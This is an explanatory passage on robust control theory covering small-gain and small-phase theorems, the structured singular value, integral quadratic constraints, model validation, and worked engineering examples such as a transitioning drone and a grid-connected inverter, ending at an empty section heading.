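Singular values describe how much a matrix stretches vectors, but there is no equally obvious measure of how much it rotates them. *Phase Analysis of MIMO LTI Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) defines the phases of a matrix C using the values x*Cx for all vectors x of length 1, which fill a convex region of the complex plane. If the region excludes zero, the two rays from zero that just touch it mark the largest and smallest phases of C. The paper's *small-phase theorem* guarantees that two stable systems in negative feedback form a stable loop if their largest phases add up to less than 180° at every frequency, positive and negative. Passivity is the special case in which the phases of each system stay within ±90°, but the theorem also allows one system to exceed 90° if the other stays far enough below it.

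Phase has been harder to work with than gain. The gains in a ring of any number of systems multiply, but *A Cyclic Small Phase Theorem* (2023) reports that earlier definitions of phase did not suit rings of three or more. Under the definition of Chen, Wang and their co-authors, a matrix whose region contains zero has no phase. Baron-Prada, Anta and colleagues remove this restriction with a different geometric method in *Mixed Small Gain and Phase Theorem* (2025). *Phase of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) extends the small phase theorem to nonlinear systems.

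For unmodeled dynamics, the more serious difficulty is that phase is usually unknown where the model is poor. If the loop with two lags also contains a third lag of 0.1 seconds, the total phase lag passes 180° at 4.6 radians per second, and a phase test fails above that frequency. A gain test fails below 2.8 radians per second, where the loop gain exceeds 1. *When Small Gain Meets Small Phase* (2022) proves that a phase condition at low frequencies can be combined with a gain condition at high ones. In this example, the switch from phase to gain can be made at any frequency between 2.8 and 4.6 radians per second. This approach suits most engineering models because their errors grow with frequency.

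*Scaled relative graphs* put gain and phase into one picture. Suppose two inputs to a system differ by Δu and the corresponding outputs differ by Δy (here Δ just means a difference). This pair gives a point at distance ‖Δy‖/‖Δu‖ from zero, at the angle whose cosine is ⟨Δu, Δy⟩/(‖Δu‖‖Δy‖), together with its mirror image below the real axis. The system's graph is the set of all such points. A loop is stable if the graph of one system keeps a positive distance from the inverse graph of the other, even as the first system is scaled down to zero. For the lag 3/(s + 1), the graph is the circle from the last example. The inverse graph of the other lag, with the minus sign of the feedback included, is the vertical line through −1/3. Scaling down shrinks the circle towards zero but never moves it left of zero, so the distance is always at least 1/3 and the loop is stable. The small-gain theorem uses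 only distances from zero, so it would replace the circle with a disk of radius 3 and the line with everything outside a disk of radius 1/3. Those two regions overlap, so the theorem cannot show that the loop is stable.

Several papers from 2026 develop scaled relative graphs. The small-gain theorem doesn't apply to an integrator, which has infinite gain, but the integrator's graph is simply the imaginary axis without zero. Chen, Khong and Sepulchre (2026), in *Scaled Relative Graph Separation for Unbounded Nonlinear Systems*, prove a separation theorem that allows one system with infinite gain in the loop. To use it, the engineer has to find a path of systems, continuous in a version of the gap metric, from a loop known to be stable to the loop being studied. They note that constructing the graph of a general system is challenging, which limits how far the method can replace a simple gain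 bound.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Is Almost All You Need*, study when these graphical tests are as sharp as the small-gain test is for a full unknown matrix. At a single frequency, with the axis for measuring angles fixed in advance, they find that separation is both necessary and sufficient whenever the region that bounds the unknown is symmetric about that axis. If an engineer knows that the unknown has gain at most 2 and an angle within ±30°, testing against exactly those bounds therefore adds no conservatism at that frequency. For asymmetric regions, separation is generally not necessary, and for whole dynamic systems they prove only that the test is sufficient. *Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026) reduces conservatism in another way. For a single loop with a perturbation of unknown phase, its test accepts some combinations of high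 gain and small phase that the standard test rejects.

### Gain as a function of signal size

A single number describes the gain of a linear system well, because doubling the input doubles the output. Nonlinear systems may have no finite gain, or one that is far too pessimistic at most amplitudes. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, replace the number with an increasing function γ of the input's size. Ingalls and Sontag, in *A Small-Gain Theorem with Applications to Input/Output Systems, Incremental Stability, Detectability*, call this the fundamental work of its kind. Each part of the loop has to satisfy

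|y(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖u‖) + d

where ‖u‖ is now the peak size of the input. The term β is the effect of the initial state x(0), which fades to zero over time, and d is a constant offset. Rounding a measurement to the nearest multiple of 0.1 shows what the offset is for. The rounding error can be 100% of a small signal, so as an ordinary block it has gain 1. But it never exceeds 0.05, so it also fits the new bound with γ as small as one likes and d = 0.05.

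The product of gains becomes a composition of functions. Roughly, a signal of size s that passes through both gain functions has to come back smaller than s. The exact condition demands a margin:

(Id + ρ₁) ∘ γ₁ ∘ (Id + ρ₂) ∘ γ₂(s) ≤ s

Here Id is the identity function, ∘ means that the function on the right acts first, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are unbounded increasing functions. For linear gains γ₁(s) = g₁s and γ₂(s) = g₂s, suitable ρ₁ and ρ₂ exist exactly when g₁g₂ < 1.

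It matters how far the loop gain stays below 1. For example, suppose a part returns e²/(1 + e) for a positive input e, which is always less than e. If this output is added to an outside signal u and fed back as the input, then e = u + e²/(1 + e), which gives e = u/(1 − u). An outside signal of 0.9 produces an internal signal of 9, a signal of 0.99 produces 99, and at 1 there is no finite solution. The loop gain is below 1 at every amplitude, but the equation requires the part's input to exceed its output by u, and that difference is always less than 1.

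Jiang and colleagues took this condition from earlier work by Mareels and Hill and added the effect of the initial state. Their proof also requires that the state of each part can grow without bound only if its inputs or outputs do too. If the condition holds only for s above some threshold, the outputs still settle into a bounded range, though not necessarily to zero. If it holds only below a threshold and the offsets are zero, the loop is stable for small enough deviations. An engineer can therefore limit a proof to the amplitudes for which they have a usable bound.

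Teel and colleagues work through a loop in which one part has no finite gain at all:

ẋ = Ax + B sat(z)

ż = −z + ε(e^|x| − 1)

The function sat clips its input at ±1, and A makes the first equation stable on its own. Let γ̄ be the gain of that equation without the clipping, again measured by peak values. However large z becomes, the clipping eventually keeps |x| within γ̄, and an x of that size makes z at most ε(e^γ̄ − 1). The loop satisfies the theorem if this is less than 1, the level at which clipping starts:

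ε < 1/(e^γ̄ − 1)

For γ̄ = 1 the limit on ε is 0.58, and for γ̄ = 5 it is 0.0068. The classical theorem gives no limit here, because the ratio of e^|x| − 1 to |x| grows without bound.

*An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* extends the result to any number of nonlinear systems connected in any pattern. With constant gains, the network is stable if every eigenvalue of the matrix of gains between the systems has magnitude less than 1. For two systems that affect only each other, the eigenvalues are ±√(g₁g₂), so the condition is again g₁g₂ < 1.

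## The structured singular value

When Δ represents several separate components, the block that would destabilise the loop may need connections between them that don't exist. For instance, a neglected lag in a throttle doesn't receive the signal from a sensor elsewhere in the machine. The plain small-gain test still allows for such connections, so it can reject loops that the real components could not destabilise.

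### One loop, two unknowns

Take a known part M with the rows (0, 10) and (0.05, 0), and two independent scalar unknowns:

z₁ = 10w₂,  z₂ = 0.05w₁,  w₁ = δ₁z₁,  w₂ = δ₂z₂

The largest singular value of M is 10, so the plain test guarantees stability only for unknowns smaller than 0.1. The block that causes instability at that size feeds a tenth of z₁ directly into w₂, but neither component connects those two signals. In the actual loop, a signal passes through both unknowns and is multiplied by 0.5δ₁δ₂ on each trip. It returns unchanged only if δ₁δ₂ = 2, which requires at least one of the δ's to have a size of at least √2. The loop therefore stays stable for unknowns up to about fourteen times larger than the plain test allows.

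The *structured singular value*, written μ, turns this calculation into a definition. In the form that Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, use,

μ(M) = 1 / min{σ̄(Δ) : Δ has the given structure and det(I − MΔ) = 0}

where σ̄ is the largest singular value. If no Δ of that structure makes the determinant zero, μ is 0. A zero determinant means that some signal comes back unchanged after one trip round the loop. In the example μ = 1/√2, or 0.71, so the loop is stable for all unknowns of size up to 1, although the plain test rejects it.

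For a dynamic system, the engineer computes μ of M(jω) at each frequency. If M is stable and the unknowns are stable linear systems with gain at most 1, the loop is stable for all of them exactly when μ is below 1 at every frequency. Wu proves this in *Robust Control Lecture 3* by shrinking Δ to zero, which leaves the stable nominal loop. As Δ grows back to full size, the loop can become unstable only if some Δ along the way makes the determinant zero at some frequency. No Δ in the family does this when μ is below 1 at every frequency, so the loop stays stable.

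The value of μ depends on the structure as well as on M, and it doesn't behave like an ordinary measure of size. If we split the example into one matrix that contains only the 10 and another that contains only the 0.05, neither closes a loop, so μ is 0 for both, but μ is 0.71 for their sum. An engineer therefore can't show that a system tolerates each of two omissions separately and conclude that it tolerates them together.

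### Bounds from below and above

Two extreme structures lead back to familiar quantities. If every unknown is the same number δ, the determinant vanishes when 1/δ is an eigenvalue of M, and μ equals the *spectral radius* ρ(M), the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue. If Δ is a full matrix, μ equals σ̄(M). A larger family can only raise μ, so for any structure in between

ρ(M) ≤ μ(M) ≤ σ̄(M)

These bounds can be far apart. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has a spectral radius of 0 and a largest singular value of 2.

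A change of units improves the upper bound. Suppose that we measure both signals at port i in units that differ by a factor dᵢ. The unknown δᵢ is the ratio of those two signals, so it stays the same, while the entry of M in row i and column j is multiplied by dᵢ/dⱼ. With the d's on the diagonal of a matrix D,

μ(M) = μ(DMD⁻¹) ≤ σ̄(DMD⁻¹)

and the engineer can look for the D that makes the right-hand side smallest. In the first example, d₂/d₁ = 14.1 turns both the 10 and the 0.05 into 0.71, which is the exact value of μ. Most of the pessimism of the plain test came from the units. Packard and Doyle show that the search is a convex problem, since σ̄(DMD⁻¹) < β holds exactly when M\*D²M − β²D² is negative definite, and this condition is linear in D². A computer can therefore find the best scaling reliably.

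The lower bound improves in a similar way. Multiplying each row of M by a number of magnitude 1 leaves μ unchanged but can change the eigenvalues. Flipping the sign of the second row in the matrix above gives an eigenvalue of 2, so μ is 2. The best choice of multipliers always reaches μ, but the search has local maxima and may stop below it. Any lower bound comes with a specific Δ that destabilises the loop. An upper bound below 1 proves that no Δ in the family can destabilise it.

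According to Wu, the structured singular value equals its scaled upper bound when 2S + F ≤ 3, where F is the number of full blocks and S is the number of repeated scalars (single unknown numbers that appear at several ports, such as a mass that enters two equations). A scalar that appears once counts as a full block. The bound is therefore exact for three full blocks, or for one repeated scalar and one full block. With four or more blocks, the bound is not always exact, as Dahleh and colleagues point out.

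Software adds another approximation. *dkpy* (Adams, Dahdah and Forbes, 2025) describes an open-source package that computes the upper bound on a grid of frequencies. The bound doesn't underestimate μ at those frequencies, but μ may rise above 1 between them without being detected.

### Performance as one more block

Stability alone is rarely enough. A cruise control is useless if it keeps the car's speed bounded but lets every hill change it by half. Suppose the gain from the disturbance to the weighted error must be below 1 for every plant in the family. By the small-gain theorem, this is equivalent to the system remaining stable when any block of gain at most 1 feeds the error back to the disturbance. Dahleh and colleagues therefore add such a block to the diagram, although it corresponds to no component of the system, and require μ < 1 for the uncertainty block and the fictitious block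 together.

With one input and one output, the answer has a simple form. The matrix M is then a column a times a row b, so the determinant is 1 − Σδᵢaᵢbᵢ. It vanishes soonest when all the terms point in the same direction, which gives μ = Σ|aᵢbᵢ|. Let W₁ be the weight on the relative model error and W₂ the weight on performance, and write S for 1/(1 + L) and T for L/(1 + L). The condition is

|W₁T| + |W₂S| < 1

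The first term alone is the test for robust stability, and the second is the test for performance on the nominal model. Dahleh and colleagues try a weight W₁ that allows a model error of 5% at low frequencies and 100% at 20 radians per second. With L = 20/(s + 1), the condition holds for W₂ = 13.15 up to 1 radian per second, so the loop tracks sine waves in that range to within 7.6% on every plant in the family. The sum of the two terms peaks at 0.95, slightly above the 0.92 they report.

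If such a loop passes both separate tests, the sum is below 2 and the joint requirement can't fail by much. Plants with several inputs and outputs have no such limit. One of Wu's examples is a textbook model of a distillation column. Its steady-state gain matrix has rows (87.8, −86.4) and (108.2, −109.6), and both outputs respond with a time constant of 75 minutes. A controller that inverts this model can give each output its own loop with L = 0.7/s, and on the nominal model both outputs approach their targets smoothly. If the first actuator is 20% stronger than the model assumes and the second 20% weaker, the loop remains comfortably stable, with all deviations decaying at least as fast as e^(−0.56t). But when the operator requests a rise of 1 in the first output, that output reaches 5.8 before it settles. The two inputs have nearly opposite effects in this plant, so the controller has to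 apply large commands whose effects mostly cancel, and the effects of small errors in those commands don't cancel.

Wu uses weights to model this kind of error, 20% in each input at low frequencies, and adds a two-by-two block for performance. He searches for a controller with a low μ using *DK-iteration*, which alternates between finding the best controller K for a fixed scaling D and the best scaling for a fixed controller. Each step is tractable, but the joint problem isn't convex, so the procedure may reach a design that is only locally best. Packard and Doyle knew of no convex method for the joint problem.

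### Real parameters

Up to this point the unknowns could be any complex number at each frequency, which suits neglected dynamics because they shift phase as well as size. A mass or a stiffness is a real number, and treating it as complex can be very costly. Consider again Lall's mass on a spring, with the same three error bounds, and suppose that the damping is a tenth of the critical value. With complex unknowns the formula for μ gives

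(0.1mω² + 0.2cω + 0.3k) / |k − mω² + jcω|

which peaks at 2.2, while the plain test gives 2.8. Both tests fail. But no mass on a spring with positive damping and stiffness is unstable. The smallest real error that stops deviations from dying away is one that removes the spring altogether, at 3.3 times the declared 30%, so with real unknowns μ is only 0.3. A complex stiffness describes a spring whose force arrives slightly early or late, and such a spring could feed energy into every swing.

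Restricting the unknowns to real numbers brings two other difficulties. The first is computing time, because a hard problem called *max-cut* can be restated as a question about μ. Max-cut is the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. It is NP-hard, which means that every known exact method can take a time that grows extremely fast with the size of the network, and a method that avoided this would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly.

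Let xᵀLx be the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all lines of the network (L here is a matrix, not a loop gain). If xᵢ is 1 for points in one group and −1 for points in the other, each line between the groups contributes 4. Now build a loop in which a signal passes through n real unknowns xᵢ in parallel, then through L, then through n further real unknowns yᵢ whose outputs are added, and finally through one more real unknown t. The signal returns unchanged when

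t · yᵀLx = 1

If no unknown exceeds k in size, the maximum of the left side is k³ times four times the largest cut, so μ³ is four times the largest cut. An algorithm that computed μ quickly for every matrix could therefore solve max-cut quickly too. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (Noferini and Poloni, 2026) mentions a related result, that it is NP-hard even to decide whether an affine subspace of real matrices (a set defined by linear equations) contains a singular matrix.

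Even when μ is hard to compute exactly, it may be easy to approximate. For a triangle graph, the largest cut and μ are both exactly 2. The scaled upper bound, which ignores that the seven unknowns are real, is 2.08.

The other difficulty is that μ can jump. Packard and Doyle prove that it varies continuously with M when the unknowns are complex. With real ones it need not. Consider

ẋ = −((k − 1)² + ε)x

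where k is an unknown real number with nominal value 0. If ε = 0, then k = 1 stops the decay and μ is 1. If ε is one millionth, no real k stops it and μ is 0. A test result that depends on the sixth decimal place of the model is not much of a guarantee.

Frequency grids make this worse. The cruise control with two neglected lags becomes unstable when bK exceeds 4.41. If bK is a real number within 50% of 3, its range includes unstable loops. The correct μ exceeds 1 only at 2.1 radians per second and is 0 at every other frequency above zero, so a grid that misses the critical frequency does not reveal the instability. Engineers often add a small complex part to each real unknown, which restores continuity and widens the spike in μ enough for a grid to catch it, but adds some conservatism.

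### Unknowns that vary or are nonlinear

The scaling D may be different at each frequency as long as every unknown is linear and constant in time, because such a system returns a sine wave at the frequency at which it arrived. A component that changes over time can turn a slow signal into a fast one. In the loop

z₁ = 1.2/(s + 1) · w₂,  z₂ = 1.2s/(s + 1) · w₁

the first path is strongest for slow signals and the second for fast ones. No single frequency gets through both at full strength, and μ peaks at 0.85. Two time-varying unknowns could pass the signal to each path at the frequency that suits it best. To cover them, D has to be constant, and the best constant scaling gives a bound of 1.2, so the test fails. Constant scalings also work for nonlinear unknowns, because measuring a component's input and output in a different unit doesn't change its gain.

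*Integral quadratic constraints* bring these cases under one method. Lenssen, Talitckii and colleagues (2025), in *A μ-Analysis and Synthesis Framework for Partial Integral Equations using IQCs*, credit it to Megretski and Rantzer and trace its roots to stability theory of the 1960s. For a block with input z and output w, such a constraint has the form

∫₀ᵀ (V₁₁z² + 2V₁₂zw + V₂₂w²) dt ≥ 0

for every input and every T. The choice V₁₁ = 1, V₁₂ = 0 and V₂₂ = −1 says that the gain is at most 1. Setting V₁₂ = 1 and the other two to zero says that the block is passive. The loop is stable if the known part satisfies the opposite inequality with some margin, provided that the loop is well posed and the family also contains every scaled-down version of each block. An engineer who knows several such facts about a component can add the constraints together with any positive weights, and the scalings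 of μ analysis are one instance of these weights.

An actuator that clips its command shows how much the extra information helps. Its output w always has the same sign as its input z and is never larger in magnitude, so w(z − w) ≥ 0. Suppose it is in negative feedback with k/(s + 1)², where k > 0. If we describe the actuator only as a block of gain 1, the small-gain test proves stability for k below 1. If we use w(z − w) ≥ 0 instead, the real part of k/(s + 1)² only has to stay above −1 at every frequency, which it does for every k below 8. Popov's criterion from the 1960s, which also uses the fact that the clipping doesn't change over time, proves stability for every positive k.

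Lenssen and colleagues extend the upper bound on μ to systems that contain delays or whose state is spread out in space. In their examples, the structured test is much less conservative than the unstructured one.

### An aircraft in transition

Cai and Lovera (2025), in *Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight*, apply the test to a drone that takes off vertically on eight rotors and then accelerates to 13 metres per second, a speed at which its wings can carry it. They want one set of controllers to handle both the changing airspeed and a loss of up to 60% of the actuators' effect. They choose six airspeeds, describe everything that can vary around each as a weighted relative error, and compute μ for each axis. In the table, the first number in each pair is for stability and the second is for stability and performance together.

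| Airspeed (m/s) | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 / 1.051 | 2.75 / 2.748 | 3.57 / 3.71 |
| 1 | 0.872 / 0.953 | 1.963 / 1.964 | 0.306 / 1.086 |
| 4 | 0.758 / 0.993 | 0.93 / 0.987 | 0.898 / 0.997 |
| 7 | 0.731 / 0.959 | 0.977 / 0.988 | 0.134 / 0.973 |
| 10 | 0.690 / 0.952 | 0.686 / 0.974 | 0.523 / 0.977 |
| 13 | 0.639 / 0.831 | 0.69 / 0.984 | 0.859 / 0.988 |

At 4 metres per second and above, every value is below 1, though some only slightly. At hover, the yaw value is 3.57, so the proof covers only 28% of the declared error. Cai and Lovera cite earlier work reporting that stabilising the aircraft in these conditions is almost impossible, and they leave this task to a pilot, who could easily control a hovering drone.

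That seems too pessimistic about the aircraft, since multicopters hover under automatic control every day. The form of the uncertainty block is a likelier explanation. The air doesn't resist rolling at hover but resists it a little at 0.8 metres per second, so the relative error at zero frequency is 100%, as with the sealed and the leaky water tank. A controller that removes steady errors has T = 1 at zero frequency, which would put μ for roll at about 1, very close to the 0.996 in the table. The pitch and yaw models also develop a slow oscillation as the airspeed rises, and near its frequency the relative error can be well above 100%. A description that allows for errors in the denominator might lead to a quite different conclusion about the same controllers.

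Since the study tests each axis separately, with one real block per axis, its stability values are the same as the plain small-gain test would give. Structure affects only the second number in each pair. The test omits the torque that a failed rotor on one side exerts about the other axes, so Cai and Lovera use a nonlinear simulator to examine it. With three rotors at half strength and the control surfaces 20% weaker, the typical roll error was 0.19 degrees, compared with 3.15 degrees for an LQR design. The two simulated fault scenarios are useful evidence but cover far less than the whole family.

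### An inverter on a weak grid

Solar and wind plants feed the grid through electronic inverters. Engineers commonly assess their stability by plotting the eigenvalues of the loop gain matrix over frequency and reading gain and phase margins from the plot. Yazdani and Lotfifard (2026), in *Generalized Nyquist Criterion Limitations and Misconceptions for Frequency Domain Stability Analysis*, object that these margins assume the same error in every channel. They construct a two-channel loop that has an infinite predicted gain margin but becomes unstable when the gain of one channel falls to 0.92 of its nominal value.

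The margin is misleading because the matrix's eigenvalues don't reflect the size of its entries. Both eigenvalues are 1/(s + 2), which would be harmless as a loop gain, but individual entries reach 34 at low frequencies and nearly cancel when the eigenvalues are computed. If only one channel's gain is wrong, the loop becomes unstable when that gain falls to 0.934 of its nominal value, a drop of 6.6%. If the two channels err in opposite directions, an error of 3.4% in each is enough. An analysis that gives each channel its own uncertainty block detects this immediately.

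Their model of a real installation, a 10 MVA inverter on a weak grid, is a less dramatic example. The eigenvalue plot predicts a gain margin of 1.53. This is correct if the grid's resistance and inductance rise together, because the loop then becomes unstable at an increase of about 54%. If only the inductance rises, the limit is an increase of 148%. In a third case, the resistance rises by 186% while the inductance falls by 38%, and there are also 18% errors in the inverter. In the last two cases, the total grid impedance could grow by more than the predicted factor before the loop became unstable. So the margin described this installation's stability boundary poorly, but not dangerously so in the cases they report.

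For the μ test, Yazdani and Lotfifard place each unknown where it arises. They allow errors of 5% in the measurements and in all parameters, and add neglected dynamics that grow with frequency. Placing the unknowns takes care because the inverter's controller works in rotating coordinates, where independent errors in the three phases of the line no longer look independent. Assuming a diagonal Δ there would mean testing the wrong family of perturbations. They leave measurement noise out of the stability test because it is a disturbance.

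### Fragile controllers

A μ test covers only the errors represented by blocks in the model, and designers usually include blocks for the plant but not for the controller. In *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal?* (1997), L. H. Keel and S. P. Bhattacharyya examined published controllers designed with H-infinity, μ and other optimal methods. They found that minute changes in the controllers' coefficients could make the loops unstable. Such changes are unavoidable because computers round numbers and engineers adjust settings on site.

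The journal printed an objection by P. M. Makila with Keel and Bhattacharyya's reply, as *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998). Makila argued that the problem was already well known and easily fixed by a different optimisation criterion, and that the examples were badly chosen. In *Fragility problem revisited*, Moreira and Basilio showed that the margin Keel and Bhattacharyya had used can be very conservative, and proposed two measures of fragility that are not.

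A margin on coefficients can exaggerate a controller's fragility. Suppose a controller has one coefficient of 0.01 and another of 10,000, and we express a change as a fraction of the norm of the coefficient vector. Deleting the small coefficient then counts as a change of one part in a million, although no rounding error would delete it. Fragility measured this way may depend more on how someone wrote the controller down than on the loop.

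Some fragility is real, however. In a loop with one input and one output, multiplying the controller by a factor has exactly the same effect as multiplying the plant by it, so Doyle's LQG loop is just as sensitive to a tiny rise in the controller's gain as to one in the plant's. Makila's remedy would help there, since the criterion in that design doesn't account for gain errors anywhere. An optimiser reduces tolerance to any kind of error that its criterion omits if doing so improves the criterion's value even slightly. Scherer prevents this for controller errors by treating the controller as another uncertain component, which gives those errors their own block and weight.

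## Where the bound on the neglected part comes from

All of these tests take the size of Δ as given. Engineers usually get that number from a mixture of physics, experiments and judgement.

A physical law can limit an effect even at frequencies that nobody has tested. Signals travel through a 100-metre cable at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so they arrive half a microsecond late, and the formula for a neglected delay gives the resulting error at every frequency. But a law covers only the effects that somebody thought to apply it to. The cable calculation, for example, doesn't account for a loose connector. Some laws also don't determine the number that the bound depends on. A metal bracket always has some damping, but it may have very little.

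Experiments can reveal effects that nobody listed, provided the test excites them. But they only cover the inputs that someone tried, and the theorems require a limit that holds for all inputs, so engineers use judgement to cover the rest. An engineer who measures an error of 20% and allows 40% in the weight is relying on experience with similar machines. Even if that experience is excellent, the 40% limit is an assumption in the proof.

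### What data can refute

In *Model Validation*, Smith and Doyle (1992) call the choice of these bounds "a poorly posed problem". They instead take the model and its bounds on noise and Δ as given, and test whether any allowed combination of the two could have produced the measurements exactly. If none could, the model is wrong or at least one of the bounds is too small. If one could, the model is consistent with that experiment but may fail a later one. An earlier version of the paper had the more accurate title *Model Invalidation* (Smith and Doyle, 1989).

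At a single frequency the test is simple. With the multiplicative form and measurement noise V, the output is Y = H₀(1 + WΔ)U + V. If |Δ| ≤ 1 and |V| ≤ ν, the data are consistent with the model exactly when

|Y − H₀U| ≤ |H₀WU| + ν

Suppose H₀ = 1 and an input of 1 produces an output of 1.3. A weight of 0.2 with a noise limit of 0.05 allows a discrepancy of only 0.25, so the measurement rules out that pair of bounds.

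The general version finds the least noise needed to explain the data at each frequency when Δ has a gain of at most 1. If the total energy of that noise exceeds the allowed amount, the model fails the test. The calculation closely resembles that of μ, and it doesn't assume that the physical system is linear, because its assumptions apply to the model being tested. Smith and Doyle also suggest using it to detect faults. If the Δ needed to explain the data grows steadily, a component may be wearing out, and a sudden jump may mean that one has failed.

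Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994), in *A time-domain approach to model validation*, work with sampled signals and reduce the question to convex feasibility problems or linear programs, which computers can solve efficiently. Such a test can rule out a bound that looks safe, even with only two samples. Suppose that an unknown linear block, constant in time, receives a single pulse of size 1 and returns 0.8 followed by 0.5. These outputs contain 89% of the input's energy, so a gain of 1 seems possible. But the same data show, without a second experiment, that two such pulses in a row would produce 0.8 and then 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The output energy would be at least 2.33 from an input energy of 2, so the block's gain is above 1.

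Data can show that a bound is too small, but without further assumptions no finite amount of data can show that it is large enough. If a block fits a record of N samples, it will fit equally well with a second path added in parallel that delays the input by N samples and multiplies it by 1,000. The added path outputs zero throughout the record, yet the new block has a gain of about 1,000.

### Telling noise from neglected dynamics

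In the example with an output of 1.3, the discrepancy of 0.3 could be all noise, all model error, or some of each. Unlike noise, neglected dynamics can destabilise a linear loop, so an engineer who attributes the whole discrepancy to noise gets a model that fits the data but doesn't show the risk of instability.

Oomen and Bosgra (2008), in *Estimating disturbances and model uncertainty in model validation for robust control*, trace the difficulty to noise models that limit only the size of the noise. Such a model allows "noise" that follows the input perfectly, which is really a response of the plant. To separate the two, they apply the same periodic input many times. Whatever changes between repetitions is disturbance, and the engineer can estimate its variance and draw a disk that contains it with, say, 95% probability. The engineer then looks for the smallest Δ that accounts for the rest.

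A larger input also helps distinguish model error from noise. If the engineer raises the input from 1 to 10, a 30% model error produces a discrepancy of 3, while noise still produces about 0.3. Oomen and Bosgra show that the part of the model error that noise could explain is inversely proportional to the input's amplitude. But the method treats the plant as linear, and a real valve or motor may behave quite differently at ten times the usual amplitude.

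Engineers can also fit a second model, called a *model error model*, that predicts the first model's discrepancies from the input. If past inputs help to predict the discrepancies, part of the discrepancies comes from neglected dynamics, and engineers can use the fitted response and its margin of error to estimate the size of the weight at each frequency. The margin also depends on assumptions about the second model, which is usually linear.

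### A resonance between the test frequencies

Suppose that the neglected part is a small bracket with the response

Δ(s) = 0.01ω₀² / (s² + 0.002ω₀s + ω₀²)

Suppose the neglected part is a resonant mode with a static gain of 0.01 and a damping ratio of 0.001. At the resonant frequency ω₀, its gain is 0.01/(2 × 0.001) = 5. An engineer who tests at 0.95ω₀ and 1.05ω₀ measures gains of 0.103 and 0.098. If the rest of the loop has a gain of 1 in this range, the engineer would estimate a gain product of about 0.1 from those measurements. The true product reaches 5, and the loop is unstable if the phase is unfavorable.

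The bracket's gain exceeds 1 only within about 0.5% of ω₀. Without knowing ω₀, the engineer would need roughly 235 test frequencies for every factor of ten in frequency to be sure that one falls inside that band. Each test also has to run for many cycles, because a lightly damped resonance builds up slowly. At exactly ω₀, the bracket's response reaches only 0.3 times the input after ten cycles and takes about 36 cycles to exceed the input.

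The measurements give one sign of a possible resonance, a phase drop of almost 180° between the two tests. The same drop can occur without a resonance, because a response that shrinks smoothly through zero also changes sign, and its magnitude need never exceed 0.1. Stable systems can match any finite list of values at the test frequencies and still behave very differently in between.

### Assumptions that turn data into a bound

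To rule out hidden peaks, the engineer has to assume something about the behaviour between tests. One common assumption concerns how fast the response to a sharp tap dies away. If h(t) is that response and |h(t)| ≤ Ce^(−at) for known C and a, the gain is at most C/a at every frequency. The frequency response then also changes by at most C/a² per radian per second, so tests spaced δ apart give

gain ≤ largest measured value + Cδ/(2a²)

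For the bracket, C is about 0.01ω₀ and a is 0.001ω₀. The limit C/a is then 10, twice the true peak, and requires no tests. Tests can improve on it only if their spacing δ is less than 2a, which here is 0.2% of ω₀. In this example, the limit depends almost entirely on the assumed decay. An engineer who assumed decay fifty times faster would calculate a limit of 0.2. Both measured gains are below 0.2, so they would seem to support that limit, but the true peak would be 25 times higher.

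A direct limit on the slope of the frequency response can replace a decay rate, but it has the same weakness because it assumes there are no sharp resonances.

Assuming a known *order*, or number of state variables, is much stronger. If the engineer knows that the neglected part is a single resonance with no other dynamics, three numbers describe it completely. Two noise-free measurements of size and phase are then enough to calculate the peak of 5 from 5% away. Noise makes this much less reliable, because at 0.95ω₀ the damping shifts the phase by only 1.1°, and a phase error of just over half a degree can double the calculated peak. A second bracket would also invalidate the calculation.

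### Worst-case and probabilistic bounds

The bound also depends on an assumption about the noise. *Set-membership* methods assume only a limit on its size. They keep every model that could have produced the data with noise within that limit, and use the worst one. Probabilistic methods assume a distribution for the noise and accept a small chance δ that the bound is wrong.

Suppose an engineer repeatedly applies an input of 1 to a plant that multiplies it by an unknown g, and each measurement has an error between −0.1 and 0.1. The set-membership interval runs from the largest measurement minus 0.1 to the smallest plus 0.1. If every error equals 0.1, for instance because the sensor has an offset, this interval stays 0.2 wide however many measurements are taken, but it contains g. A 95% confidence interval that assumes independent errors spread evenly over that range is only 0.023 wide after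 100 measurements, but it is centred 0.1 away from g and misses it.

When the errors are independent and evenly spread, the set-membership interval is the narrower of the two, at about 0.004 on average. But it gets this narrow only when some errors fall close to each limit. If the engineer cautiously sets the limit at 0.15, the interval never gets narrower than 0.1.

For dynamic systems, the two approaches led to separate lines of research. In *What do we know about learning and the Linear Quadratic Regulator?*, Matni contrasts two analyses of the same method. Helmicki and co-authors mainly considered adversarial disturbances. Tu and co-authors later gave a probabilistic analysis, proving that, for a stable system, the number of samples needed to approximate the response within a given H-infinity error grows only polynomially.

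Matni presents a complete probabilistic procedure. The engineer runs N experiments, fits the matrices A and B of a linear model, calculates error bounds for them and designs a controller that tolerates errors of that size. With probability 1 − δ, once N is large enough, the controller stabilises the plant and its cost exceeds the optimum by a fraction of at most about

C √((n + p) log(1/δ) / N)

where n is the number of states and p the number of inputs (C here is a new constant). Halving this bound takes four times as many experiments, while cutting δ from 5% to 0.05% takes only about 2.5 times as many. In a simulated server-cooling problem, a design that ignored the estimation errors let the servers overheat about 10% of the time.

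The constant C depends on the true plant, which the engineer doesn't know. The accuracy of the fit also depends on the motion that the inputs excite least. If the test signals put a hundredth as much energy into that motion, the same accuracy takes about a hundred times as many experiments. The probability δ accounts only for unlucky noise. The theorem assumes that the plant is linear and that the experiments measure all its state variables, so a neglected lag or bracket would violate these assumptions no matter how small δ was. Conformal calibration of learned models makes weaker assumptions, but it still assumes that future cases resemble past ones.

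### Estimating μ from experiments

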